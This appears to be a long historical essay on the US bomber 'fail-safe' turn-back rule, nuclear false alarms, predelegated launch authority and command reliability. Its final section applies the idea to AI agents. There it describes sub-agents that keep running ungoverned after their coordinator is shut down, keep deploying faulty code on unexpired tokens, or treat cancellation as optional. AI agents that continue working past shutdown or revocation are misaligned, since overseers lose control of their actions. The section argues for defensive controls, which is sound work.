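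Averages can also hide large differences between launches. If crews miss messages independently, about five in every 100 will miss the go-code each time. If they all depend on one transmitter that fails one time in twenty, every crew will miss the go-code on about one launch in twenty, and none will miss it on the others. The average is five missed orders per 100 crews in both cases, but in the second the country sometimes loses the use of all its bombers at once. Jamming or the destruction of a headquarters could cause such a shared failure, and the enemy could choose when it happened.

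If bombers continued to their targets by default, failures that affected all of them at once would make accidental attacks rarer but much larger. In 19 out of 20 false alarms, every bomber would return, and in the other one, all 100 would go on to their targets.

The formula also starts with the bombers already in the air, so it cannot show how often SAC should launch them. A rule that makes each launch safer gives commanders a reason to launch more often. If each launch became half as dangerous but SAC launched three times as often, the total risk would rise by half. The formula also treats the chance of a Soviet attack as fixed, although Soviet leaders who saw the bombers coming might attack because of them.

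## The objection that recallable launches raise the risk of war

Some critics accepted that the crews would probably turn back as briefed, but still thought the launches were dangerous. Soviet commanders could not check the American crews' orders. If they saw bombers coming, they might attack before the bombers reached their turnaround point.

### The Soviet complaint of April 1958

On 18 April 1958 Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, accused the United States of flying nuclear-armed bombers over the Arctic towards the Soviet Union. His government asked the UN Security Council to stop the flights. He made the accusation a day after he began talks with Western ambassadors to prepare for a summit, according to the National Guardian (1958), an American weekly.

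Soviet leaders had raised the danger before. In November 1957 General Power said in Paris that American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs were constantly in the air. Ten days later the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American publisher William Randolph Hearst Jr. that such flights could start a war by accident. *Soviet Propaganda on the Nature of the Nuclear War Threat* (1958), a study by the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, the US agency that monitored foreign radio, traces the Soviet campaign to this exchange. Power's remark is hard to reconcile with the fact that SAC did not begin its first long trial of an airborne alert until September 1958.

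Gromyko's main objection on 18 April was that American generals might fail to call the bombers back in time. The turn-back rule already answered this, because it didn't require anyone to call them back. Christian Herter told the White House that the idea behind the rule, "Fail Safe", had been public since November 1957.

Arkady Sobolev, the Soviet delegate, made a better argument when the Council met on 21 April. He said that meteors and electronic interference showed up on Soviet radar too. If Soviet bombers set off for the United States whenever that happened, the two air fleets would notice each other over the Arctic, and each side would conclude that a real attack was under way. By this argument, a war could start if one government misread the other's bombers, even if every crew on both sides obeyed its orders to turn back and every radio worked.

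The complaint annoyed Eisenhower, but he was also annoyed with the Pentagon. According to the State Department's record of his talk with Herter, he expressed "real distress" that press releases apparently approved by the Defense Department had led to the protest. He telephoned Donald Quarles to tell him so.

The United States proposed to the Council an international inspection zone in the Arctic to guard against surprise attack. The secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, called it a first step that governments could take without waiting for a summit. The UN Security Council's *Eight Hundred and Seventeenth Meeting* (1958) records the votes on 2 May. Ten of the eleven members supported the American draft, but the Soviet Union vetoed it. By the American delegate's count, this was the eighty-third Soviet veto. The Council then rejected a Soviet draft by nine votes to one, with Sweden abstaining.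 That draft called on the United States to stop sending nuclear-armed aircraft towards other countries' frontiers, and recommended an early summit.

Sobolev withdrew only an earlier draft resolution, and the Soviet complaint stayed before the Council until the votes. Time had wrongly reported that the Soviet Union withdrew the complaint after a day's debate.

Henry Cabot Lodge, the American delegate, said after the veto that the Soviet complaint looked like an attempt to keep American bombers on the ground, where they would be "sitting ducks for a surprise attack." That danger had led SAC to adopt positive control. Sobolev replied that the American draft was propaganda and did not remove the threat. Inspection might have helped each government tell a false alarm from an attack, but SAC would still have been free to launch its bombers at the next alarm.

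Soviet motives were open to suspicion. In the two weeks after Gromyko's protest, the monitoring agency counted 249 Soviet radio commentaries on the flights, and only 15 were for listeners at home. Sobolev's argument could still be sound, and at least one American with military experience had a similar worry. In a warning that Soviet commentators readily quoted, General Phillips, the military correspondent of the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch*, said that if an atomic bomb went off by accident in the United States, the government might blame an enemy and strike back.

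### How an accident could lead to a war

Neither delegate had explained why a government that saw a few unexpected bombers would start a nuclear war over them. Two years later, Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist who had worked at RAND, took up that question in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960). He complained that novelists had described the path from accident to war in more detail than analysts had. He started from the premise that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." A meteor on a radar screen is harmless unless it leads someone to order an attack, so he wanted governments to work on that decision as well as on preventing accidents.

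A government that fears an attack compares the war it would start with the worse war it might suffer if it waited. Schelling's reasoning can be written as a formula, though he did not use one. Let *p* be the probability that Soviet leaders assign to an imminent American attack. If they strike first, they suffer a loss *F*. If they wait, they suffer a larger loss *W* if the United States attacks and nothing if it does not. Striking first looks better to them only if *pW* is greater than *F*, or equivalently, if *p* is greater than *F*/*W*.

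Suppose *F* is 60 and *W* is 100. Soviet leaders would then strike first only if they thought an American attack was more than 60 per cent likely. If they gained nothing by striking first, *F* would equal *W*, and no suspicion could justify a first strike. Schelling therefore called the advantage of striking first the "crucial premise" of accidental war. A country whose forces can survive an attack has time to wait for better evidence. Its enemy knows this and so has less reason to fear a hasty attack.

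A positive control launch raises *p*, because bombers heading north make an American attack look more likely to Soviet leaders. It also raises *F*, because a Soviet strike can no longer catch those bombers on the ground, so the retaliation would be heavier. If the launch moved *p* from 5 to 50 per cent and *F* from 60 to 95, Soviet leaders would still have good reason to wait. If it moved *p* to 70 per cent and *F* only to 65, striking first would look better.

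These numbers are made up, but they show why the size of the alert force mattered. In 1958 SAC had only 12 per cent of its aircraft on alert, so a launch would have alarmed Soviet commanders while leaving most American bombers on the ground. But even in October 1957 the alert bombers had carried 138 nuclear weapons, and Soviet leaders could hardly have dismissed retaliation on that scale.

Schelling applied the same reasoning to the airborne alert. He was willing to suppose, as critics said, that it was more prone to accidents than keeping bombers on the ground, but he argued that a force could be accident-prone without being "accidental-war-prone." With some bombers safely in the air, American leaders would feel less need to act on an unclear warning, and Soviet leaders would be less afraid that the Americans would act on one.

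This defence works better for a patrol than for a sudden launch. Soviet radar operators could get used to bombers that flew similar routes every day. An emergency launch would be unusual, and it would come when American commanders already thought something was wrong. The Air Force also wanted the Soviet Union to notice some of its launches. Time reported that the United States had put alert crews in the air during the 1956 Suez crisis so that they would appear on Soviet long-range radar as a threat. A government that uses bombers to make threats cannot count on its opponent to see the next launch as only a precaution.

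The two governments were also less cautious with nuclear weapons than people often suppose. Leitenberg (1995), in *Nuclear Weapons and 50 Years of International Political History*, found that officials often threatened, proposed or considered using them, and not just in the famous crises over Berlin and Cuba. Soviet leaders did not know about most of the secret discussions, but they heard the public threats.

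Each side's precautions could also prompt the other to take more. An essay published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, which campaigns for the abolition of nuclear weapons, describes how this could happen. One side gets a false alarm and raises its readiness while it checks. The other side detects this and takes its own precautions, which the first side then sees as evidence that the alarm was real. In the formula, each step raises *p* for the other side.

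An article in Air & Space Forces Magazine answered Schelling's general worry that a force able to strike by surprise may tempt an enemy to strike first. The article argued that wars follow a visible build-up, so many American bombers would already be in the air and safe from attack when war seemed likely. That argument relies on the kind of early warning that RAND had thought unlikely to be more definite than "Perhaps". It also assumes that the extra flights would not make the crisis worse.

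Schelling saw another danger in how an alert ends. If both countries go on full alert after an accident, each is fairly safe while it stays there, but the first to relax may expose itself to attack. He wanted them to have ways of agreeing quickly on a "synchronized relaxation". Under positive control, fuel limited how long the United States could wait. By 1961 the first bombers needed about six hours to reach their fail-safe points, and after a similar flight home they would land with tired crews and little fuel. Soviet commanders who had kept their own forces ready would know that many American bombers were out of action until ground crews could refuel them. Washington and Moscow had no direct line for settling the matter until they set up the "hot line" in 1963.

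### What SAC's bombers did in real false alarms

The American denial in 1958 relied on the record reported by Time, in which no emergency launch had taken a bomber as far as its fail-safe point. The magazine was correcting a news agency report about an imaginary SAC flight, which Soviet propagandists had used as evidence. But the record was short, because SAC had started its ground alert less than seven months earlier. Time also did not give the number of emergency launches, so its readers could not tell how often bombers had been launched and returned.

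Better evidence comes from 1979 and 1980, when the United States had missiles as well as bombers on alert. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the later incidents from declassified documents and a Senate report. In those years, officers at the main command centres held 1,500 to 2,000 telephone conferences a year about signals that might indicate missiles. They judged that fewer than 100 a year could involve a threat to North America.

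Accounts of the major false alarms often mix up their dates. *5 Cold War Close Calls* dates the first to the morning of 9 November 1979, when a technician at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) accidentally ran a training program that simulated a Soviet attack. Commanders sent up ten fighters, ordered the president's airborne command post to take off and warned missile crews to get ready. Burr's 2001 account seems to combine two incidents, because it puts both the training program and the night-time telephone call that woke Zbigniew Brzezinski in 1980. The program ran on that November morning. The night-time alarm, when Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 missiles, fits 3 June 1980 and had another cause.

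At about 2.25 that morning, Washington time, SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes SAC's duty controller had ordered the alert crews to board their aircraft and start their engines, which he had the authority to do on his own. NORAD's sensors had detected no launch. The display cleared, and SAC told the crews to shut down their engines but stay on board. Then the display showed 2,020 land-based missiles.

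By about 2.40 every command post was convinced that the data were wrong. Yet ten minutes later the duty officer at the Pentagon convened a higher-level conference, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. SAC ended its alert 33 minutes after the first false reading.

On 6 June the fault came back. SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles, and crews again went to their aircraft and started their engines, although the officers now knew the equipment could produce false readings. NORAD reported within four minutes that there was no attack, but SAC did not stand its crews down until 13 minutes after the conference closed.

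In both incidents, the controller took the sort of easy, reversible step that RAND had recommended in 1956, and people found the mistake while SAC's bombers were still on the ground. Soviet radar could not detect a bomber starting its engines in the United States, so SAC gained time without showing the Soviet Union anything like the approaching air fleet that Sobolev had described. The incidents therefore support preparing in stages, but because SAC did not launch its bombers either time, they don't show how Soviet leaders would have reacted to a launch.

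They also show how readily trained people can follow a procedure when they have good reason to doubt the warning. The 2023 reconstruction concludes that SAC's officers relied heavily on the numbers on one display even though they had direct data from satellites and radars. It attributes this to the assumption behind their checklists that a Soviet attack could come at any minute. Positive control was also based on that assumption.

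### Safeguards that make room for more risk

The political scientist Scott Sagan studied SAC's accidents and near misses in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Engineers often add backups to make a system safer, so that if one part fails, another will catch the mistake. Sagan argued that this can go wrong. Backups that look independent may fail together. They also make the system more complicated, so its operators understand it less well, and they can give an organisation the confidence to do more dangerous things.

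Positive control is a fairly clear example of the last problem. White let Power launch the alert force in March 1958 because the turn-back rule seemed to make a launch safe. By July, officials wanted about 190 practice flights with real bombs aboard in the first year.

Suppose that without the turn-back rule SAC would launch its bombers once in some period. That launch carries a 1 per cent risk that a bomber attacks by mistake and a 0.1 per cent risk that the Soviet Union reacts by going to war, or 1.1 per cent in all. The rule cuts the first risk to 0.01 per cent per launch but leaves the second unchanged. If SAC then feels safe enough to launch 20 times, the total risk of war is about 2.2 per cent, twice what it was without the rule.

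SAC's defenders would answer that keeping bombers on the ground was also risky, and that this calculation omits that risk. If ready bombers discouraged a deliberate Soviet attack, the extra launches might have been worth the danger, but nobody could measure either effect.

In June 1980, a safeguard caused false alarms of a missile attack. NORAD's computers constantly sent the other command centres a message giving the number of incoming missiles, to show that the line was working. A faulty 47-cent computer chip began putting the digit 2 into the message at random, so the message reported missiles that did not exist. NORAD later changed the message's format.

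Sagan's best-known example of safeguards that could fail together involves the radar station at Thule in Greenland. To prevent a false alarm if the radar went silent, SAC kept a B-52 nearby whose crew could report whether the base was still there. On 21 January 1968, one of these B-52s caught fire and crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base. The conventional explosives in its hydrogen bombs went off and scattered radioactive material, but there was no nuclear explosion. A nuclear explosion could have cut off contact with the radar and the bomber at the same moment, and the United States could have mistaken this for a Soviet attack.

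Khrushchev had raised a similar possibility ten years earlier. After the 1958 bomb accident in South Carolina, the Foreign Broadcast Information Service recorded him asking what would stop Americans from mistaking the accidental explosion of one of their own bombs for a surprise attack.

On 17 January 1966, two years before the Thule crash, a B-52 collided with its tanker over Palomares, Spain. Burr notes that the United States nearly lost a hydrogen bomb off the coast and that the crash left radioactive debris on Spanish soil. At least three other B-52s carrying nuclear weapons had crashed during or after airborne alert flights since 1961, near Goldsboro, North Carolina; Yuba City, California; and Savage Mountain, Maryland. None of these crashes happened because a crew missed or disobeyed an order. The turn-back rule controlled where a bomber could go but did not protect it from fire or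 collision.

The Air Force could point out that the bombs' own safety devices prevented a nuclear explosion each time. It could also cite the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when SAC kept an eighth of its bombers on airborne alert. Crews flew 2,088 missions in about a month without a significant accident, and President Kennedy gave Power a flight safety award. But SAC also let B-52s carry on with one engine shut down during that month, accepting a larger risk per flight while flying far more often. The United States ended the armed patrols the day after the Thule crash.

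A crew could also fly to the wrong place. Sagan describes a nuclear-armed B-52 that strayed off its Arctic route in August 1962 and came within about 300 miles of Soviet airspace. Two months later, at the height of the Cuban crisis, an American U-2 spy plane flew deep into Soviet airspace. Its pilot had been dazzled by the northern lights on an air-sampling flight, and Soviet fighters climbed after him, according to MiGFlug, a company that sells flights in military jets. The U-2 was not part of SAC's alert force and carried no bomb, but the turn-back rule also depended on navigation, since a crew had to know where it was to turn round at the right point. Placing the fail-safe points well outside Soviet territory left room for some navigation errors, including the B-52's.

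### *Fail-Safe* and its critics

Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler's novel *Fail-Safe* (1962) brought these worries to a large audience. In the story, a technical fault sends a group of SAC bombers the order to attack. The crews fly past the fail-safe point and refuse spoken orders to come home, because they were taught that an enemy could imitate the president's voice. One bomber destroys Moscow, and the president has New York bombed to convince the Soviet leaders that the attack was a mistake.

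The philosopher Sidney Hook argued in *The Fail-Safe Fallacy* (1963) that the book misrepresented positive control, under which an equipment failure should bring the bombers home. The Air Force responded to the book with the film *SAC Command Post*, but Burr found no evidence that it ever showed the film. He suggests that advertising SAC's readiness to "prevail if we have to fight" may have become awkward once President Johnson was trying to improve relations with Moscow. The film left out the risks of the airborne alert and the secret arrangements for commanders to order nuclear use without the president.

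Hook was right about silence, because the real procedure was about as good as any rule for human crews could be at preventing a war caused by a message lost before the fail-safe point. But the fault in the novel produces a false order, and a rule about what to do in silence does not protect against one.

Authentication protected against false orders. A single broken part would have had to send a valid code and then pass the crew's cross-checks and the separate confirmation that *Time* described, so the accident in *Fail-Safe* was very unlikely but not impossible. The novel is more realistic about what happens after the crews accept the order, since a real crew past the fail-safe point would also have continued unless it received and believed a recall. As Wohlstetter had conceded, the procedure could not stop a genuine order that a president gave by mistake.

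An earlier novel, Peter George's *Red Alert* (1958), starts its war with a deliberate act by a SAC general. Schelling admired how carefully George had worked out the scheme, but did not take it as evidence that SAC was so loosely organised. He thought the climax deserved the most attention because in it the American and Soviet governments bargain over how to stop the war while the bombers are still flying. SAC could drill its crews to turn back, but it had no procedure for persuading Soviet leaders to wait until the bombers had done so.

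## The objection that the order to proceed may not get through

General LeMay feared the opposite failure, in which the United States was attacked and could not respond. According to Feaver and Geers in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, he argued in 1950, while he commanded SAC, that senior officers must be able to act if a surprise attack destroyed Washington. The turn-back rule made this worry more pressing. If crews go home when they hear nothing, an enemy can defeat the bombers without hitting any of them by keeping the order to proceed from reaching them.

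The Soviet Union would have had to hit about 70 bases almost at once to destroy the alert force on the ground. After takeoff, however, every crew was waiting for the same message, which began with the president and passed through one headquarters near Omaha on its way to the radio stations. If an enemy killed the president, destroyed the headquarters or jammed the radios early in the war, it would then have had to block the go-code for about six hours, until the first bombers reached their fail-safe points. Most crews had no spare fuel to circle while the government found a new leader.

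Bombers that continued by default would not have had this weakness, because killing the president after they took off would not have stopped them. But a Soviet leader would have had to keep the go-code from almost every bomber. If only a tenth of the 129 bombers on alert in October 1957 had heard it, about 13 would have gone on to their targets. He also had no way to test such an attack beforehand.

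### Always and never

The political scientist Peter Feaver calls the underlying problem the *always/never dilemma*. In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Feaver (2017) told a Senate committee that deterrence requires that the United States can always use its nuclear weapons, even after a devastating attack, while safety requires that nobody ever uses one by accident or without authority. Measures that help meet one requirement often make the other harder to meet.

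Feaver also distinguishes a system that fails safe from one that would "fail impotent". A single bomber that turns back because its radio is dead has failed safe, and the rest of the force can still attack. The force fails impotent if every bomber turns back because nobody could send the order. The turn-back rule can lead to either result, depending on how many crews miss the message. Feaver warns that an enemy who expects the whole force to turn back has a strong reason to strike early in a crisis, which also worried Schelling.

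Feaver and Geers add civilian control as a third requirement, which can conflict with the other two. Letting more officers order an attack makes a response more certain but weakens elected leaders' control, even if none of those officers makes a mistake.

### More ways to send the order

SAC could send the go-code by several routes, so that losing one would not stop the order. The benefit depends on whether the routes fail independently. Suppose there are three, each with a 20 per cent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all three fail only 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2³). But if there is also a 5 per cent chance of something that disables all of them together, such as a nuclear explosion that disturbs the atmosphere, the total chance of failure rises to about 5.8 per cent. A fourth route of the same kind would reduce it only to about 5.2 per cent.

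Extra routes for the order to proceed add little risk if the added stations only relay a code that they do not hold in advance. A station that can take over from headquarters is riskier, because it must be able to produce a valid order itself.

SAC's best-known backup was an airborne command post, nicknamed Looking Glass. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes it as a second means of controlling the bombers and launching land-based missiles if an attack disabled the normal system. A moving aircraft was harder for the Soviet Union to find than SAC's headquarters in Omaha. According to SAC-ACCA, a veterans' association, President Kennedy directed in January 1961 that one of these aircraft should always be in the air. SAC kept one flying from 3 February 1961 until 24 July 1990, and the crews flew more than 281,000 hours without an accident.

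Looking Glass could replace the headquarters but not the president. If an attack had killed the country's leaders before they decided anything, the general on board would have had no order to send, even with a working radio. The Federation of American Scientists credits Looking Glass with guaranteeing that American forces would act "only in the precise manner dictated by the President," but no aircraft could guarantee that. The flights also reduced safety, because they put a succession of officers, far from any superior, in charge of equipment that could send the go-code.

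### The solar storm of May 1967

On 23 May 1967 a solar storm disrupted both American warning radars and long-range radio. Knipp, Ramsay and colleagues, some of whom were Air Force forecasters when it happened, reconstructed the storm in *The May 1967 great storm and radio disruption event* (2016).

The storm began around midday, central US time, with a series of solar flares. At 606 megahertz, the sun's radio emission was the strongest yet recorded. The missile-warning radars in Alaska, Greenland and Yorkshire worked at 440 megahertz. Nobody was measuring the sun at that frequency, but Knipp and colleagues think it virtually certain that the emission there was extremely strong too. The sun was low in the sky and in view of all three sites. Commanders took the interference with the radars for Soviet jamming, which they regarded as a possible act of war.

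The air defence command, NORAD, had a small team of solar forecasters in its mountain headquarters in Colorado. They used observatory reports to persuade senior officers that the sun was the likely cause. SAC had prepared bombers for takeoff, but they apparently stayed on the ground. Knipp told EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* that some crews seem to have reached the runway, though no detailed accounts from each base exist.

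The storm also interfered with the radio that SAC would have used to reach those crews in flight. SAC's main system, GIANT TALK, used high-frequency radio, which travels beyond the horizon by bouncing off electrically charged layers of the upper atmosphere. X-rays from the flares altered those layers on the sunlit side of the Earth, so they absorbed the signals. That night, protons from the sun began arriving over the polar regions, where they blocked most high-frequency radio on and off for more than a week. The storm also disrupted the higher frequencies that SAC used as a supplement.

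Knipp and colleagues argue that a launch would have been provocative and that SAC might have been unable to recall the bombers. They write that crews were trained to "complete the mission" unless clearly recalled. That was true only beyond the fail-safe point. If SAC was still briefing its crews as it had in 1958, bombers that took off on this false alarm and lost radio contact would have come home.

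The storm is therefore a good example of why SAC wanted the rule. But if the Soviet Union had been attacking that day, the same radio failure would have sent the bombers home. Because the storm both raised the alarm and blocked the orders, a planner who treated warning and communication as separate risks would have underestimated the danger. The evidence is limited, since the account of the decision to hold the bombers rests mainly on the memories of people who were there, tributes to the forecasters' commander and a later Air Force summary, rather than on SAC's own records.

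### Authority to act without the president

Better radio could not help if nobody was left to give the order. Eisenhower's remedy was *predelegation*, permission given in advance for a subordinate to order nuclear use if the president could not be reached. He began in the mid-1950s with weapons for defending American airspace. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) recounts that he authorised broader instructions on 22 May 1957 and that officials were still revising them in May 1960. Power could therefore complain in October 1957 that he had no authority to use a nuclear weapon, because Eisenhower had approved the principle but the commanders did not yet have their instructions.

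The instructions covered a nuclear attack on the United States and major attacks, nuclear or not, on large American forces abroad. If Soviet-led armies had overrun American troops in West Germany with conventional weapons, the American commander in Europe could have responded with nuclear weapons.

A bomber crew that heard nothing had to turn back, but under predelegation a commander who could not reach Washington during an attack could send the crew the go-code himself. An enemy who killed the president might therefore cause the bombers to attack instead of stopping them.

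The Joint Chiefs tried to limit the permission. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* told SAC's commander that his authority would last only until he could contact the president or a successor, and that he had to make sure he did not assume it "through accident or misinformation." The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* gave another commander parallel instructions. He first had to try every means of communication. Once he had established that contact was impossible, he could assume that the United States had been attacked. He then had to warn the crews of his manned forces that they might be recalled before they reached their targets, so after his order those crews would continue by default.

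This is troubling because accidents and natural events can also cut communications. But censors removed much of both documents, and the missing parts may contain further safeguards. Burr also notes markings that suggest later versions replaced both documents.

Feaver and Geers explain why presidents accepted the risk. Predelegation cost almost nothing, while communications that could survive every possible attack would have been hugely expensive and perhaps impossible to build. Predelegation was also faster than working down the legal line of succession, where few officials knew the war plans. If command had instead passed automatically from one officer to the next, several people could have been acting as president when communications were restored. Predelegation let the president choose the conditions in advance and, in theory, take back control once contact returned, though Feaver and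 Geers doubt this would have been easy in the middle of a war.

The main drawback was that no technical lock could enforce the conditions. A commander who might have to act alone needed everything required to issue a valid order. He could therefore make an unauthorised order look genuine to everyone below him, and crews who authenticated it correctly would have obeyed. Eisenhower relied on choosing a few trustworthy people. He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and he thought delegating to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out."

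General Power held one of the few posts to which the president had delegated authority to use nuclear weapons. Feaver and Geers report that he told Congress he had "conditional authority." Kennedy's advisers urged him to end the arrangement, but he left Eisenhower's instructions in force. Power seems to have been sure that they allowed him to send the go-code if he lost contact with Kennedy. But the surviving text of SAC's instructions allows retaliation only if a nuclear attack has "in fact" occurred, so a dead telephone line would not be enough. The public record doesn't show how strictly Power would have applied that condition.

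According to Feaver and Geers, LeMay told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw the Russians massing their aircraft for an attack, he would destroy the planes before they took off. This gives some reason for concern, because a commander who thinks this way may not wait for proof that bombs have fallen.

The instructions could also commit the country to far more than a president would have wanted. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, published the record of a White House meeting on 14 October 1968 about the standing orders, code-named Furtherance. If the president died or disappeared during an attack, these orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, whichever country was responsible and even if the attack was accidental or conventional. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, told President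 Johnson, "This was dangerous." The next day, Johnson approved changes that allowed a limited response against the country responsible and required a conventional reply to a conventional attack. The old orders had been in place for years, including at least four under Johnson.

The United States reportedly planned to withdraw some or all of these permissions in 1976. In 1998, the Los Angeles Times article *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* quoted unnamed sources as saying that parts of the system still existed. The government has not said whether any remain. Giles David Arceneaux, of the University of Colorado, argues that delegating authority to use nuclear weapons to lower-level commanders early in a crisis makes the crisis more dangerous.

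### British letters and the Soviet Perimeter system

Britain keeps its nuclear weapons on submarines and gives their commanders instructions to follow if they permanently lose contact with the government. Each new prime minister writes a *letter of last resort* to the commander of each of the four missile submarines. The commander locks it in a safe and opens it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British government. One check is reportedly whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. The prime minister may order the commander to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use his or her own judgement, or to join an allied navy. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

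A letter of last resort, unlike Eisenhower's instructions, lets an elected leader make the final choice in advance, including the choice to do nothing. An enemy cannot know the choice, so killing the prime minister does not reliably disarm the submarines. A submerged submarine is also hard to find and can stay at sea for months, so its crew can keep listening for days before deciding that nobody is left, while a bomber crew had only hours of fuel. But British submarines can launch without a code from ashore, so safety depends heavily on their crews, as it did with SAC's bombers.

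The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, often known in the West as the "Dead Hand", which entered service in the mid-1980s. Former Soviet officers have described how it worked. Leaders would switch it on in a crisis. It then monitored for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, such as ground shocks and flashes of light, and checked whether the links to the military high command still worked. If it detected explosions and the links had failed, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

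Accounts differ on how much of this was automatic, but according to the best-informed ones, the officers in the bunker made the last decision. Requiring both silence and explosions made the system less likely to respond to a radio failure alone. The system also let Soviet leaders wait during an uncertain warning, because they knew someone could retaliate if they died. The danger was that a handful of junior officers would have minutes to decide on a nuclear war, with no one to consult. Feaver told the Senate that governments have long been able to remove people from the launch sequence altogether, and that strategic leaders of every generation have thought doing so extremely foolish.

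Secrecy weakened both superpowers' arrangements, because an enemy who does not know that a force can retaliate without its leaders may still be tempted to kill those leaders. Perimeter became widely known in the West only in 1993, and the first published reference to Eisenhower's instructions may date from 1983.

### Why missiles replaced the bombers' procedure

A missile stays in its silo if its crew hears nothing, so in that sense it also stops by default. But it has no fail-safe point. Its *commit point*, after which nobody can call it back, is launch, whereas a bomber flew for hours before reaching its fail-safe point.

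During the 1960s the United States put missiles in hardened silos and on submarines so that they could survive while it waited for clear evidence of an attack. By the end of the decade it had more than 1,000 on land and 656 at sea. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, told a senator in 1961 that 15 minutes' warning was enough to consult the president and launch all of SAC's alert aircraft and some of its missiles. Yet he strongly opposed firing missiles on warning. According to a witness cited by the National Security Archive (2019), he said the United States would never do so while he and Kennedy were in office, even if it needed 10,000 missiles to ensure that enough survived. In 1962 he rejected a plan for early-warning satellites, partly because hardened silos made warning less important. Positive control lost its central role because retaliation no longer depended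 on getting bombers into the air before the president had decided.

The pressure to act quickly remained. The Air Force began operating early-warning satellites in the early 1970s. Bruce Blair, who served as a missile launch officer from 1972 to 1974, recalled practising launch on warning a hundred times. In 1975 RAND estimated that the main American land-based missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. By the autumn of 1979 the American war plan included an option to launch missiles while a Soviet attack was on its way. William Odom, a White House official, wanted to cancel the option because the warning systems were "just not good enough", but his superiors kept it.

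SAC kept its bombers on ground alert, alongside its missiles, for three decades. President George H. W. Bush took the bombers and half of the missile force off alert in September 1991, according to the National Park Service's *The Airborne Command Post System*. The Air Force closed SAC the following June.

### How the United States tests the delivery of orders now

Under the 2020 Strategic Command instruction that Hayes analyses, the armed services measure the whole sequence from sending the message to releasing the weapon, including the time crews need to decode and authenticate the order and unlock the weapon. Where feasible, a test flight should begin with a practice order, so that it tests the radio and the crew as well as the missile or aircraft.

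The instruction also sets grades for some individual links. For the radio link between airborne command posts and missile silos, 99 per cent connectivity is fully satisfactory and anything below 96 per cent is unacceptable. The 95 per cent that White reported for the "go" word in 1958 would fall below that threshold, though he was measuring a different link.

Hayes's main criticism is that when planners estimate whether a weapon will reach its target, they assume that the crew has already received a valid order. In his example, a missile works 90 per cent of the time, but its crew has only an 85 per cent chance of receiving the order and acting on it. The chance of both is 0.90 × 0.85, or 76.5 per cent. A president who heard only the 90 per cent figure would be overconfident.

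These measurements also cover only the "always" half of Feaver's dilemma. They estimate how often crews would carry out a genuine order, but not how often they might accept a false one. *What Do We Want From the Nuclear Command and Control System?* (Davis, 2019) argues that the United States should put more emphasis on control and avoiding accidents as it modernises the system.

Outsiders cannot judge the results because the government has withheld the reliability figures and the number of tests required. Each service also chooses its own method of calculating reliability, subject to Strategic Command's approval. The network contains more than 200 systems. General John Hyten, who then led Strategic Command, told Congress in 2019 that he had never lost contact with the nuclear force in 27 months, but that he could not really explain why the system worked so well.

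His record came from peacetime. Hayes draws on a 1987 analysis by Ashton Carter, later secretary of defense, who argued that no single percentage could describe how well communications would work during a nuclear war. Links would fail and perhaps return as explosions disturbed the atmosphere, aircraft moved in and out of range, and generators ran out of fuel. Operators would also have to improvise, and peacetime tests cannot realistically reproduce this without loosening the controls that prevent unauthorised orders. Carter thought engineers could fix particular weaknesses, but that "the overall picture remains fuzzy".

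## The case for giving AI agents authority that expires unless renewed

A bomber crew that heard nothing turned back at the fail-safe point. Many AI agents that lose contact with whoever gave them their work instead carry on until they finish or their permissions run out. Security researchers have proposed giving agents permissions that expire within seconds or minutes unless someone renews them.

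### Sub-agents that outlive their coordinator

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written at the Gradient Institute for the Australian government, describes the failure that expiring permissions are meant to fix. A supervising agent starts several sub-agents and gives each a task. Someone then shuts the supervisor down, but the sub-agents keep running "invisibly and ungoverned".

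*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that starts 50 sub-agents to repair a company's software. Each sub-agent holds a *token*, a digital pass that lets it change the code and put the changes into use. The coordinating agent begins producing patches with security flaws, so the operator shuts it down. But the tokens last an hour, and the sub-agents can keep installing faulty code until their tokens expire.

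Some software is designed to continue by default. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes a system in which a background program runs the main agent and its sub-agents, and they keep working when the user disconnects. People can close their laptops without losing hours of work, but losing contact with the user does not stop the agents.

Reid and colleagues' first remedy is for the coordinator to signal its sub-agents to stop when it stops. This works in an orderly shutdown, but a coordinator that crashes cannot send the signal. Even in an orderly shutdown, the signal has to reach every sub-agent, just as a recall would have had to reach every bomber that continued by default. If each of 50 sub-agents has an independent 1 per cent chance of missing the signal, there is about a 39 per cent chance that at least one carries on.

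Resending the message helps only with sub-agents that are still reachable. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) points out that a sub-agent may be offline when someone withdraws the authority of the agent above it. When it reconnects, it can present a stored permission that still looks valid. Even a stop request that arrives may have little effect. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) notes that two common standards for connecting agents to tools and to each other treat cancellation as a request for cooperation, so an acknowledgement does not prove that the work has stopped.

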